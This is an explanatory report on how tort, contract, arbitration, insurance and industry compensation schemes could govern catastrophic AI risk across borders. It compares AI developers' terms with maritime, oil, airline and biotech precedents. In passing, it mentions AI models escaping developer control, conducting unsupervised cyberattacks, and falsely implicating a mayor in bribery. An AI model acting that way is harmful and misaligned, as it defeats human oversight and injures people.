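# Private Law and Insurance as Channels for International Governance of Catastrophic AI Risk

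## What private law and insurance can do where no treaty applies

Private law governs what people and companies owe one another. Contract law holds them to their promises. Tort law makes them pay for damage they wrongfully cause to strangers, such as through a car crash or a chemical leak. The state supplies the rules and the judges, but the injured party brings the case and keeps the money. Liability insurance developed to cover these debts. A firm that fears a large claim pays an insurer a fixed price to take on most of it.

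Shipowners, oil companies and insurers have used private law and insurance to pay for harm that crossed borders before a treaty applied, most famously for oil spills from tankers. Some lawyers, economists and people who work in insurance now propose using them for artificial intelligence. They hope that if developers or their insurers expect to pay for a disaster, developers will spend more on preventing one, even in a country that has signed no treaty.

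### Tort, contract, regulation, treaty

Negligence is the ordinary rule in tort. The claimant must prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would, and that this lack of care caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it was not careless, but it can still raise some defences. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes strict liability for AI developers and would remove most defences about the developer's fault or the claimant's conduct. A developer could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit it. Trout now works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and stands to gain from rules that increase demand for it.

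Developers are already subject to negligence law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many leading AI companies may be open to negligence claims today, because courts can treat voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If a company publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to safety standards, a claimant has a stronger case that those standards define reasonable care. The paper also argues that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. That may be true on balance, but because public commitments can strengthen a claim, a cautious legal department has a motive to promise little.

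A contract binds only the parties who signed it. A developer and its customer can use one to choose the governing law, pick a tribunal, cap damages or agree that one of them will carry insurance. A bystander who has no contract with the developer has to rely on tort.

Regulators set requirements in advance and punish breaches whether or not anyone has been harmed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and the largest of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. None of those duties compensates victims. Tort law can require firms to do so. It applies only after the damage, but it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which helps where regulators do not yet know which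 precautions work.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and it usually reaches a company only once a member state has written it into its own law. States can use treaties to decide what private parties owe each other, as they did in the nuclear liability conventions. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers those conventions as one model for AI. Where no such treaty exists, a contract between a Californian developer and a customer in Singapore still binds both, and a court may still hear a foreigner's tort claim. Private law can therefore apply across borders without a new agreement between governments, though it does so unevenly.

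### How insurance moves a loss

Suppose a firm buys a liability policy for a premium of $2 million a year. The firm pays the first $1 million of any loss (the retention), and the insurer pays up to $50 million above that (the limit). If the firm owes a claimant $30 million, it pays $1 million and the insurer pays $29 million. If it owes $90 million, the insurer pays $50 million and the firm pays $40 million, including the retention. The insurer may pay nothing if the policy has an exclusion, a term that removes a kind of loss from cover. Insurers commonly exclude war, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some have begun to exclude AI risks.

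Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. In the example, the insurer might keep the first $20 million of any loss it has to pay and pass the rest to a reinsurer, which would then bear $9 million of the $30 million claim. Reinsurance spreads a large loss over many companies in many countries and lets an insurer write bigger policies than its own capital could support. But the total capital behind the arrangement still limits capacity, which is the largest loss that insurers are willing and able to cover.

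A firm has less reason to avoid losses that its insurer will bear. This moral hazard grows with the size of the cover, and insurers try to limit it because they pay the resulting claims. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout lists their methods: leaving part of the loss with the policyholder, pricing each policy on that firm's own risk, monitoring its behaviour, refusing cover to firms that fall short of a standard, and declining to pay when a policyholder has broken the policy's terms. Trout asks whether these methods prevent more harm than moral hazard adds, which is the question that matters for governance. The difference is the net regulatory effect, which Trout measures against a world in which the firm faces liability without insurance. Trout finished the research before joining the AIUC, which did not fund it. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff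 doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety.

Even a firm with no insurance may take too little care, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Suppose a company has $10 billion and an accident could do $100 billion of damage. The owners would lose the $10 billion and victims or taxpayers would absorb the other $90 billion, so the company has a financial reason to take only the precautions that a $10 billion loss would justify. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. Insurance for the full $100 billion would give an insurer with capital a financial interest in preventing the whole loss, and the premium would add some of the cost of a possible future accident to the company's budget this year. But the company has little reason to buy that cover voluntarily, since most of the benefit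 would go to people who would otherwise go unpaid.

### The risk and the companies

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or damage too large for its developer to pay for. California's statute sets a lower and more precise threshold. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A wealthy developer could pay for a $1 billion accident, so liability works more or less as usual at that size. The harder problem is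 damage that exceeds what the developer can pay.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California law counts anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Frontier developers in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The State of AI Report names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as the Chinese laboratories closest to the frontier.

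How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), while DW (2026) put the Chinese lag at a few months. British and American government testers placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models at cyber tasks, which matter most for catastrophic risk (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A gap of months is still too short for any scheme to ignore Chinese developers. Most of them also publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model run, so anyone can download and alter the models. The developer then no longer controls who uses its product and may have no contract with the person who misuses it.

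### What treaties provide

No treaty settles who pays when an AI system causes harm across a border. The closest is a framework convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature. Article 9 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that make someone answerable when AI damages human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require them. The articles on the parties' duties do not set a standard of liability, cap damages, require insurance or create a compensation fund.

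In its non-binding explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists civil liability regimes among the measures a state may use to satisfy Article 9. It also says that "adopt or maintain" lets a state rely on laws it already has, so a country with ordinary negligence law could join the convention without changing who pays for harm.

The convention's scope is also narrow for this purpose. It excludes national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the convention covers a model that escapes from its developer's servers during training.

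The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the auditing firm BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three members and one other signatory still have to ratify. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

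General international law offers a different kind of claim, one against the state. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from human rights law that a state must address threats to life that arise on its territory and reach people in another state, and that AI development can be such a threat. It relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that states can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities under their authority or effective control. If the argument is right, a government that fails to regulate its developers may itself be in breach, but the developers would owe the victims nothing under that rule.

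The European Union came closer to shared rules on AI liability but gave up. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's milder proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 28 September 2022, kept fault as the basis of the claim but made it easier for claimants to prove their case, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Courts would have presumed, unless the defendant showed otherwise, that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. A study for the Parliament in September 2024 recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, which includes frontier models. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

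By then the Commission had already listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme of February 2025. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) quotes the reason, "No foreseeable agreement". The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The companion proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, had become law in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes. So the Union has some shared rules on AI harm, but its members could not agree on rules of evidence even though they share a legislature and a supreme court. An early treaty on the substance of liability that includes both the United States and China is therefore hard to imagine. Tran favours a global compensation scheme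 but does not design one because of the political and economic barriers, and observes that the debate on AI liability remains mainly within national systems.

### From a debt to a safer model

For private law to take the place of a treaty, a liability rule or contract must create a debt, a court or tribunal must declare it, the developer's assets or insurance must cover it, and the insurer, knowing it may have to pay, must set conditions in advance. A developer decides what to spend on safety long before any accident, so its spending depends on whether it expects these steps to follow. If it thinks a claim has a 50% chance of succeeding and a successful claimant has a 50% chance of collecting, it will treat a possible debt of $8 billion as one of $2 billion.

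A developer owes a debt only if some country's law makes it liable for the kind of harm in question, and the amount must rise with the damage. AI supply chains make liability uncertain. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's openly available Llama models. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but it is unsettled whether Meta would owe anything. Catastrophic misuse would add a criminal between the developer and the victims. A claimant under negligence law would have to show what reasonable care meant for a technology a few months old, and that such care would have stopped the criminal.

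To collect the debt, claimants then need a forum with jurisdiction over the developer and a decision that courts will enforce wherever the developer keeps its money. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but Tran uses the episode to show that even one person's claim raises the questions of which court should hear it and whose law should apply. A catastrophe could raise the same questions for thousands of claimants in dozens of countries.

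In a catastrophe, unlike an ordinary accident, the damage by definition exceeds what the developer can pay. Insurance has to cover the rest, which requires high enough limits and no exclusion for the event that caused the damage. To show the scale of possible losses, Trout cites the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which cost about $10 billion worldwide, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion. Insurers might one day cover a loss like NotPetya, but no private market could pay for a pandemic, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no functioning court to order payment. Private law can reduce risks of that size only by leading developers to act beforehand, including by taking precautions against smaller accidents with the same causes. Trout also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar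 lawsuits they face, which concern far smaller harms.

An insurer's conditions improve safety only if the insurer bears enough of the loss to care about it and can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Preventing accidents must also be a cheaper way for the insurer to cut its bills than winning lawsuits, which is not always the case. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers kept investigators' findings from the policyholder to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The developer must also need the policy, because one that can go uninsured, switch to a laxer insurer or set up a subsidiary to insure itself can refuse the conditions. This is a problem even within one country, and it is larger when a competitor abroad faces no conditions.

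## Choice of law, arbitration and the contracts AI developers sign

Companies that trade across borders usually agree in advance which country's law will govern a dispute and who will decide it. AI developers do this in standard terms that customers accept when they start using a model. The terms also determine who bears the loss if the model does damage, but only between the developer and its customer.

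### One dispute, from clause to payment

Suppose a software company in Singapore builds a product on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A user breaks Anthropic's usage policy by using the product to attack a Malaysian hospital's computers. The hospital sues Anthropic, and a court awards it $20 million. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include an indemnity, which requires the customer to defend Anthropic against such a claim and reimburse it for the judgment. The Singaporean company refuses to pay, arguing that Anthropic's weak safeguards were to blame.

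A choice-of-law clause names the country or state whose law governs the contract, which for Anthropic's Singaporean customers is California. California law therefore determines how to read the indemnity, which excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract. These exclusions do not mention ordinary carelessness, so the two sides would argue over whether they cover weak safeguards. The clause also excludes rules for choosing between legal systems, which might otherwise make Singaporean law apply.

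If Anthropic sends a notice of dispute and the two sides have not settled within 45 days, either can start arbitration in San Francisco before a single arbitrator, under the rules of JAMS, a private American arbitration provider. San Francisco is the seat, or legal home, of the arbitration. The hearing can take place elsewhere, but the courts at the seat supervise the process and can annul the result.

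The arbitrator finds for Anthropic and issues an arbitral award, the binding decision of a private tribunal that the parties agreed to use. An arbitrator cannot seize a bank account, and the losing company keeps its money in Singapore, so Anthropic has to ask a court there to enforce the award. It can rely on the *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (Centre for International Law, 1958), known as the New York Convention. Anthropic must supply the award and the arbitration agreement, or certified copies. The court must then treat the award as binding, without imposing substantially heavier conditions or fees than it would for a domestic one.

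The court may refuse only on the grounds in Article V. The losing company can try to prove one of the following:

- The arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party lacked the legal capacity to make it.
- The company had no proper notice of the proceedings or could not present its case.
- The award covers matters that the parties never submitted to arbitration.
- The tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed.
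- The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has suspended it or set it aside.

The court can also refuse on its own initiative if its country's law does not allow arbitration of the subject, or if enforcement would be contrary to public policy. A mistake about the facts or the law is not a ground for refusal, so the Singaporean company still has to pay if the arbitrator misread the indemnity. If the company has asked a court in California to annul the award, the Singaporean judge may wait for the outcome and, at Anthropic's request, order the company to put up security in the meantime.

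The convention also protects the arbitration clause itself. If the company had sued at home to avoid the arbitrator and Anthropic had asked for arbitration, the Singaporean court would have had to send the parties there unless the clause was void or unworkable. This duty applies to agreements in writing, which the 1958 text defines as signed documents or an exchange of "letters or telegrams". Most customers accept AI terms by clicking a button, but in 2006 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) recommended that courts treat these forms as examples, which would allow them to include agreements made online.

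The New York Convention's *Contracting States* page lists 172 parties. The United States joined in 1970, Singapore in 1986 and China in 1987. China and the United States both limit their duty to commercial disputes and to awards made in another member state. Lower Chinese courts need the Supreme People's Court's approval to refuse a foreign award. The world's two main AI powers have therefore already promised to enforce awards made in each other's territory, even though they have no treaty on who pays for AI harm. Governments found the convention easier to accept because it commits them only to enforcing whatever private parties have agreed.

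### Three contracts that did the work of a treaty

Shipowners and merchants have long used a private code to share losses at sea. If a crew deliberately sacrifices some property to save a voyage, everyone whose property was at risk contributes in proportion to its value, a practice called general average. Ports once applied different versions. Shipowners, merchants and insurers agreed common rules at York in 1864 and revised them at Antwerp in 1877, and an association of maritime lawyers, the Comité Maritime International, keeps the York-Antwerp Rules up to date. The rules apply because contracts for carrying goods refer to them, so no government has to ratify them.

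Suppose a ship worth $60 million is carrying $40 million of cargo. In a storm the crew throws $5 million of the cargo overboard and saves the rest. The loss is 5% of the $100 million at risk, so each owner bears 5% of the value of their property. The shipowner pays $3 million and the cargo owners together bear $2 million, including $250,000 borne by the merchant whose goods went overboard. That merchant receives $3 million from the shipowner and $1.75 million from the owners of the other $35 million of cargo.

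The rules work without a regulator partly because the shipowner can hold the cargo in port until its owners or their insurers guarantee their share. They also depend on shipowners and cargo owners continuing to choose them. Shipowners' groups rejected a 2004 revision as too favourable to cargo owners, and most contracts kept using the 1994 text. A compromise revision followed in 2016.

In marine salvage, a contract made up for a weakness in a treaty. Salvors traditionally worked on "no cure, no pay" terms and received a share of the value they saved. That gave them little reason to help a wrecked tanker that was worth almost nothing but could still ruin a coast. Article 14 of the 1989 Salvage Convention entitled salvors to their expenses when a ship threatened the environment, and to more if they prevented or reduced the damage. But in 1997, in a case about the tanker *Nagasaki Spirit*, Britain's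 House of Lords held that those expenses did not include any profit. Salvors argued that they could not keep tugs and crews on standby for expenses alone.

Amending the convention would have required a new round of ratifications. Instead, salvors, shipowners, property insurers and the protection and indemnity clubs (mutuals that insure shipowners against third-party claims) wrote a standard clause, SCOPIC, which salvors could use from August 1999, about two years after the ruling. A salvor whose contract includes SCOPIC can invoke it at any time without proving a threat to the environment. It pays agreed daily rates plus 25%, and the shipowner must provide $3 million of security within two working days.

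The clause also discourages salvors from invoking it needlessly. If the ordinary reward turns out to be larger than the SCOPIC payment, the salvor receives the reward minus a quarter of the difference. With an ordinary reward of $10 million and a SCOPIC payment of $6 million, the salvor would receive $9 million.

SCOPIC was possible because the 1989 convention allows the parties to a salvage contract to agree different terms. It also suited the clubs, which fund these payments, because a tug cost them less than the pollution claims they would otherwise face. An AI insurer would have the same reason to pay for emergency work on a dangerous model, provided it had covered the resulting damage.

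The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh covered workers with much less bargaining power. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks clothing brands began signing the Accord, a five-year contract with two global union federations and their Bangladeshi affiliates. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Each had to make its suppliers accept independent inspections and carry out repairs, stop buying from factories that refused, and agree commercial terms that let factories afford the work. By autumn 2014 inspectors had visited about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems. The programme later covered more than 1,600 factories and about two million workers.

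If a brand broke its promises, a union could complain to a steering committee and then go to binding arbitration. Courts could enforce the award under the New York Convention. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers repair factories on time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases and kept the brands' names confidential. In 2017 the tribunal ruled that the claims could proceed, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

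Two settlements are weak evidence about arbitration. Neither case reached a final award on the merits, so no court had to enforce one, and bad publicity and the threat of lost orders must explain some of the repairs. But the threat of arbitration was credible enough to make a brand that had fallen behind pay. Arbitration's effect on who joined the Accord is clearer. Gap had objected to the legal liability that the Accord would create, and both Gap and Walmart declined to sign. They helped found a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, under which unions could not take a brand to arbitration.

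### People who never signed

The Accord worked for garment workers because unions signed on their behalf. The Malaysian hospital in the earlier example had no one to sign for it. Its claim against Anthropic rests on tort law, so it is not bound by the arbitration clause or the liability cap, but it also has no agreed governing law, no agreed forum and no promise of payment. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the same position, including many who had never used an AI product.

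A developer and its victims could agree after a disaster to arbitrate tort claims. The award would be enforceable in most of the world, because the New York Convention covers disputes that have already arisen and non-contractual legal relationships. But a developer that expected to win in court, or expected its victims to give up, would have little reason to agree. Companies can also promise in advance to pay third parties, as tanker owners once did.

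Some rules, called mandatory law, apply whatever a contract says, even between the parties who signed it. California, whose law governs many of the American developers' contracts, does not let a party exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this rule also invalidates a clause that only caps the damages for wilful injury. Article 506 of China's Civil Code voids a term that excuses a party from liability for physically injuring the other party, or for damaging the other's property deliberately or through gross negligence.

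European law gives individuals more protection. When a foreign company targets consumers in an EU country, they generally keep the mandatory protections of that country's law, even if the contract names another country's law. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and bars manufacturers from contracting out of their liability to the people it protects. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

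These rules mainly help people who suffer physical injury and claimants who can prove serious misconduct. A business that loses money through a developer's ordinary negligence will usually be bound by the terms it accepted.

### What the developers' terms provide

The terms below are for business customers, including companies that build products on a model through an API, the interface their software uses to send requests to the model. For OpenAI, the table uses the services agreement of May 2025. *OpenAI Business Terms*, by the document-monitoring service ConductAtlas, reports that the company's January 2026 terms kept mandatory arbitration and a 12-month liability cap. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions to the cap as in 2025. The Chinese terms are those DeepSeek (2025) set for developers using its API.

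| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | Ireland for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK; California for others | Same as Anthropic | Mainland China |
| Forum | One arbitrator, in Dublin or San Francisco | One arbitrator, remotely or in San Francisco | Court for the location of DeepSeek's registered office in Hangzhou |
| Cap on what the developer owes | Customer's fees for the previous 12 months | Customer's payments in the previous 12 months | Customer's fees for the previous 12 months |
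| Stated exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | None |
| Developer indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing |
| Customer indemnifies developer for | Claims related to its inputs or data, or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its applications, its inputs, the model's outputs, or use in breach of the agreement | Claims from its own or its users' breaches, and from its illegal acts, violations of others' rights or gross negligence |

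All three caps depend on what the customer paid, whatever the size of the loss. If a customer spends $200,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $30 million, it can recover at most $200,000, or less than 1% of its loss. All three contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, though OpenAI's has some exceptions. Customers have little ability to claim more even when a developer is careless, so these contracts give developers only a weak reason to prevent large losses. Protecting their reputation and keeping customers may be stronger reasons.

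OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is greater. People who pay nothing can therefore claim at most $100. The general terms of DeepSeek (2026) contain almost the same sentence. Both limits apply only as far as local law permits.

The developers protect their customers from one kind of third-party claim. If a copyright owner sues a business for using Claude's output, Anthropic will normally defend the case and pay the judgment, and the liability cap does not apply. OpenAI makes a similar promise, but its *Service terms* (2026) remove protection for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features, a condition similar to one an insurer might impose. Neither company's standard terms offer an indemnity for deaths,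 injuries or cyberattacks. Large customers can negotiate their own contracts, however, and Anthropic has disclosed indemnities without a cap.

Customers promise more in return. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes them cover third-party claims related to any application they build on its API. If a chemical company used the API in its own plant-control software, followed every rule, and released toxic gas because the model made an error, the clause as written would require it to cover the neighbours' claims against OpenAI, without a cap. OpenAI might not be able to enforce the clause in that case, because California courts have often been reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence. Anthropic's clause is narrower. It covers claims related to prohibited uses and the customer's inputs or data, although a lawyer could argue that almost every output relates to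 someone's input.

The terms also assign responsibility for AI agents, which act for a user with less supervision than a chatbot needs. In November 2026 OpenAI made users of its agentic features responsible for the actions those features take on their behalf, and for overseeing them in proportion to the possible consequences. This is reasonable for a purchase the user could have checked, but much less reasonable for an agent that acts faster than anyone can follow, because the developer knows more about how the agent may fail and only the developer can retrain it.

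DeepSeek describes its API as a neutral, basic technology and makes the companies that build on it responsible for their products. Its general terms of 2026 are milder in that, if a user's breach leads to a claim and DeepSeek was also at fault, DeepSeek and the user share liability according to their fault. But specific terms, such as those for the API, prevail over the general terms where they conflict, and the API terms do not mention shared liability.

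In January 2025, Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek Legal Considerations for Enterprise Users* (2025) pointed out DeepSeek's choice of law and court to businesses. Suing in Hangzhou is inconvenient for a foreign customer, but a customer who won there could seek payment where DeepSeek has assets. If DeepSeek won an indemnity claim in Hangzhou against a customer in Germany, however, it might struggle to collect. The New York Convention covers arbitral awards, not court judgments, and foreign courts do not always enforce Chinese judgments.

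The American terms also have procedural limits. A European customer's contract is with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, so a customer who wins an award against it can collect only from that subsidiary's assets unless the parent chooses to pay. OpenAI's terms bar class actions. If 25 or more customers with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups the claims into batches of up to 50, each with its own arbitrator. If a model failure led 10,000 customers to file claims this way, there could be 200 separate hearings, and the arbitrators could reach different conclusions about the same model. Arbitration is also usually private, so insurers would learn less from these disputes than from court cases.

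### Who is left with the loss

Customers bear most of their own losses above the cap and the third-party claims they have agreed to cover. Developers bear the intellectual property claims they have agreed to cover and their tort liability to third parties, minus anything they can recover from customers. What an indemnity recovers is limited by what the company that gave it can pay. If the Singaporean company has $2 million, Anthropic can recover at most $2 million of the $20 million it paid the hospital, and it bears the rest. Anthropic therefore still has a reason to prevent attacks through its customers' products, even though the contract assigns the cost to the customer.

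No one has agreed to pay for damage that exceeds the combined assets of developer and customer, or for harm where a tort claim fails. The gap is wider for models with public weights. For example, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the open-source MIT licence, which disclaims liability and does not require users to indemnify the developer.

Contract law allows a developer to give victims a right to claim. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly denies rights to any third party, yet the company's consumer terms let affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors benefit from the liability limits. DeepSeek's general terms similarly cover its affiliates, suppliers, licensors and employees. None of the three business agreements requires the developer or the customer to carry insurance, or to provide security as a shipowner must when a salvor invokes SCOPIC.

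## Compensation agreements made by industries themselves

AI developers promise outsiders nothing in their standard terms, but firms in several other industries have signed contracts that entitle outsiders to compensation. After the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England in 1967, tanker owners signed an agreement called TOVALOP, and the companies whose oil they carried signed another, CRISTAL. Offshore oil and gas operators later made a similar agreement, OPOL. Airlines twice agreed by contract to pay passengers more than a treaty required. Six biotechnology companies signed *The Compact* (2010), under which governments can claim for damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms.

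| | TOVALOP | CRISTAL | OPOL | Airline agreements | The Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1969 | 1971 | 1975 | 1966 and 1995 | 2010 |
| Who signed | Tanker owners, eventually nearly all of them | Oil companies that owned cargoes | Offshore operators in north-west Europe | Airlines serving the US (1966); airlines worldwide (1995) | Six biotechnology companies |
| Who could claim | Governments; private victims from 1978 | Governments and private victims | Governments and private victims | Passengers and their families | Governments only |
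| Standard of liability | Fault presumed; strict from 1978 | Strict | Strict | Strict up to a set sum | Strict, with wide defences |
| Limit | $10 million an incident at first, $70 million from 1987 | $30 million at first, $135 million from 1987, counting the tanker owner's payment | $250 million an incident | $75,000 a passenger (1966); none (1995) | 30 million SDR an incident |
| Funding | Each owner's insurance | Levies on members' oil receipts | Each operator's insurance or assets, guaranteed by the other members | Each airline's insurance | Each company's assets or insurance |
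| Who decided disputes | Arbitrators | The company that ran the scheme | Arbitrators | Courts | Arbitrators |
| What it paid | Spill claims; total unclear | Spill claims; total unclear | Few known claims | Ordinary accident claims; total unclear | Nothing known |
| How it ended | February 1997 | February 1997 | Still in force | A 1999 treaty largely replaced them | No end announced |

An SDR, or special drawing right, is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. It was worth about $1.50 in 2010.

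### Oil spills

The *Torrey Canyon* spilled 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. To recover cleanup costs, claimants generally had to prove that the shipowner had been negligent, according to *Our History* by ITOPF, which began as the body that ran TOVALOP and now advises on spills. The owner, a Bermudan company, asked an American court to limit its liability to $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat. Britain arrested a sister ship in Singapore to get security for its claim, and Britain and France eventually settled for a combined £3 million.

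TOVALOP took effect in October 1969, once the owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined. The following month, governments adopted a treaty on the same subject, the Civil Liability Convention, but it did not take effect until 1975. TOVALOP reversed the burden of proof, so a tanker owner had to pay a government's clean-up costs unless the owner could prove it was not at fault. Private claimants such as fishermen and hotel owners were excluded until 1978, when the members admitted them and accepted strict liability, bringing the agreement into line with the treaty.

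CRISTAL added a second layer of compensation, paid by cargo owners. Under the 1987 terms, the owner of a 50,000-ton tanker that caused $60 million of damage would have paid about $25.7 million, the TOVALOP limit for a ship of that size. CRISTAL would have paid the other $34.3 million, because its own limit for such a ship was about $69 million. The oil companies shared CRISTAL's costs in proportion to the oil each had received.

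The two agreements covered spills in countries that had not joined the treaties. They were meant to be temporary, and by the 1990s the industry worried that a free substitute gave governments a reason not to ratify the treaties. Both agreements ended on 20 February 1997, soon after revised treaties with higher limits and compulsory tanker insurance took effect.

OPOL was also supposed to be temporary. Operators in the North Sea signed it in 1974 while nine governments negotiated a convention on pollution from seabed drilling. Six countries signed that convention in 1977 and none ratified it, partly because they disagreed about whether a coastal state could impose unlimited liability on operators in its own waters. OPOL probably made the convention's failure easier to accept, and it has now operated in the convention's place for more than fifty years.

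OPOL has lasted partly because it is voluntary only in name. *Financial Security Mechanisms to Cover Biodiversity Damage* (Faure and Jiang, 2023) notes that an operator must join OPOL to obtain a British drilling licence. Each member has to prove that it can pay, and a member that relies on its own assets instead of insurance needs a high credit rating, such as an A from Standard & Poor's. If a member still defaults, the others pay its share. That guarantee would matter most after a large accident, but OPOL's limit of $250 million is small compared with what such an accident can cost. Faure and Jiang report that BP set aside $20 billion from its own resources after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, 80 times the OPOL limit.

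### Airline passengers

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped what an airline owed for the death of a passenger on an international flight at about $8,300. A 1955 amendment doubled the cap, but the United States still considered it far too low. In November 1965, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the convention. Its withdrawal would have exposed airlines to unlimited claims in American courts. Just before the notice expired, airlines agreed to pay up to $75,000 a passenger on any journey that included a stop in the United States, and to give up the defence that they had taken all necessary precautions. The United States stayed in the convention and later made the agreement a condition of flying there.

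The airlines could do this without a new treaty because the Warsaw Convention allowed an airline and a passenger to agree to a higher liability limit by special contract, and the ticket served as that contract. People on the ground had no ticket, so if a plane crashed into a town, their compensation depended on their own country's law.

Governments tried to raise the limit in a 1971 protocol that never took effect. Japanese airlines waived the limit for their own passengers in 1992, and in 1995 members of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, began signing an agreement to do so worldwide. Most adopted terms that required an airline to pay the first 100,000 SDR of proven loss even if it had not been careless. The airline could avoid paying the amount above that if it showed that it had taken all necessary measures to prevent the loss. Governments put much the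 same two-part structure into the Montreal Convention of 1999. This is the clearest case of a private agreement that became a treaty, and it helped that airlines had already operated under the terms for several years and found that they could get insurance for the liability.

### What the biotechnology companies promised

The Compact grew out of negotiations under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, which are genetically modified plants, animals and microbes that can reproduce or pass on their genes. From 2004 its members discussed who should pay if such an organism damaged another country's biodiversity. *A Compact (Contractual Compensation Mechanism) Concerning Recourse in the Event of Damage* (2008), written by the industry's trade association, CropLife International, reports that delegates kept asking why the companies did not stand behind their products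 if those products were so safe. BASF, Bayer CropScience, Dow AgroSciences, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta offered the Compact in response. It came into force in September 2010 (CropLife International, *Plant Science Industry Establishes The Compact*, 2010), a month before governments adopted their own treaty.

A member must pay for damage from its organism even if it took reasonable care. But the Compact defines damage very narrowly, as a measurable, significant and adverse change in a species or in an ecosystem on which some species depends. To measure the change, the government must establish the earlier conditions using evidence from the previous 25 years. The change is significant only if a species can no longer maintain itself in the long run, its range has shrunk to an unsustainable level, it no longer has enough habitat, or another species that depends on it cannot survive. The member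 owes nothing if the species or ecosystem will recover naturally within a reasonable time.

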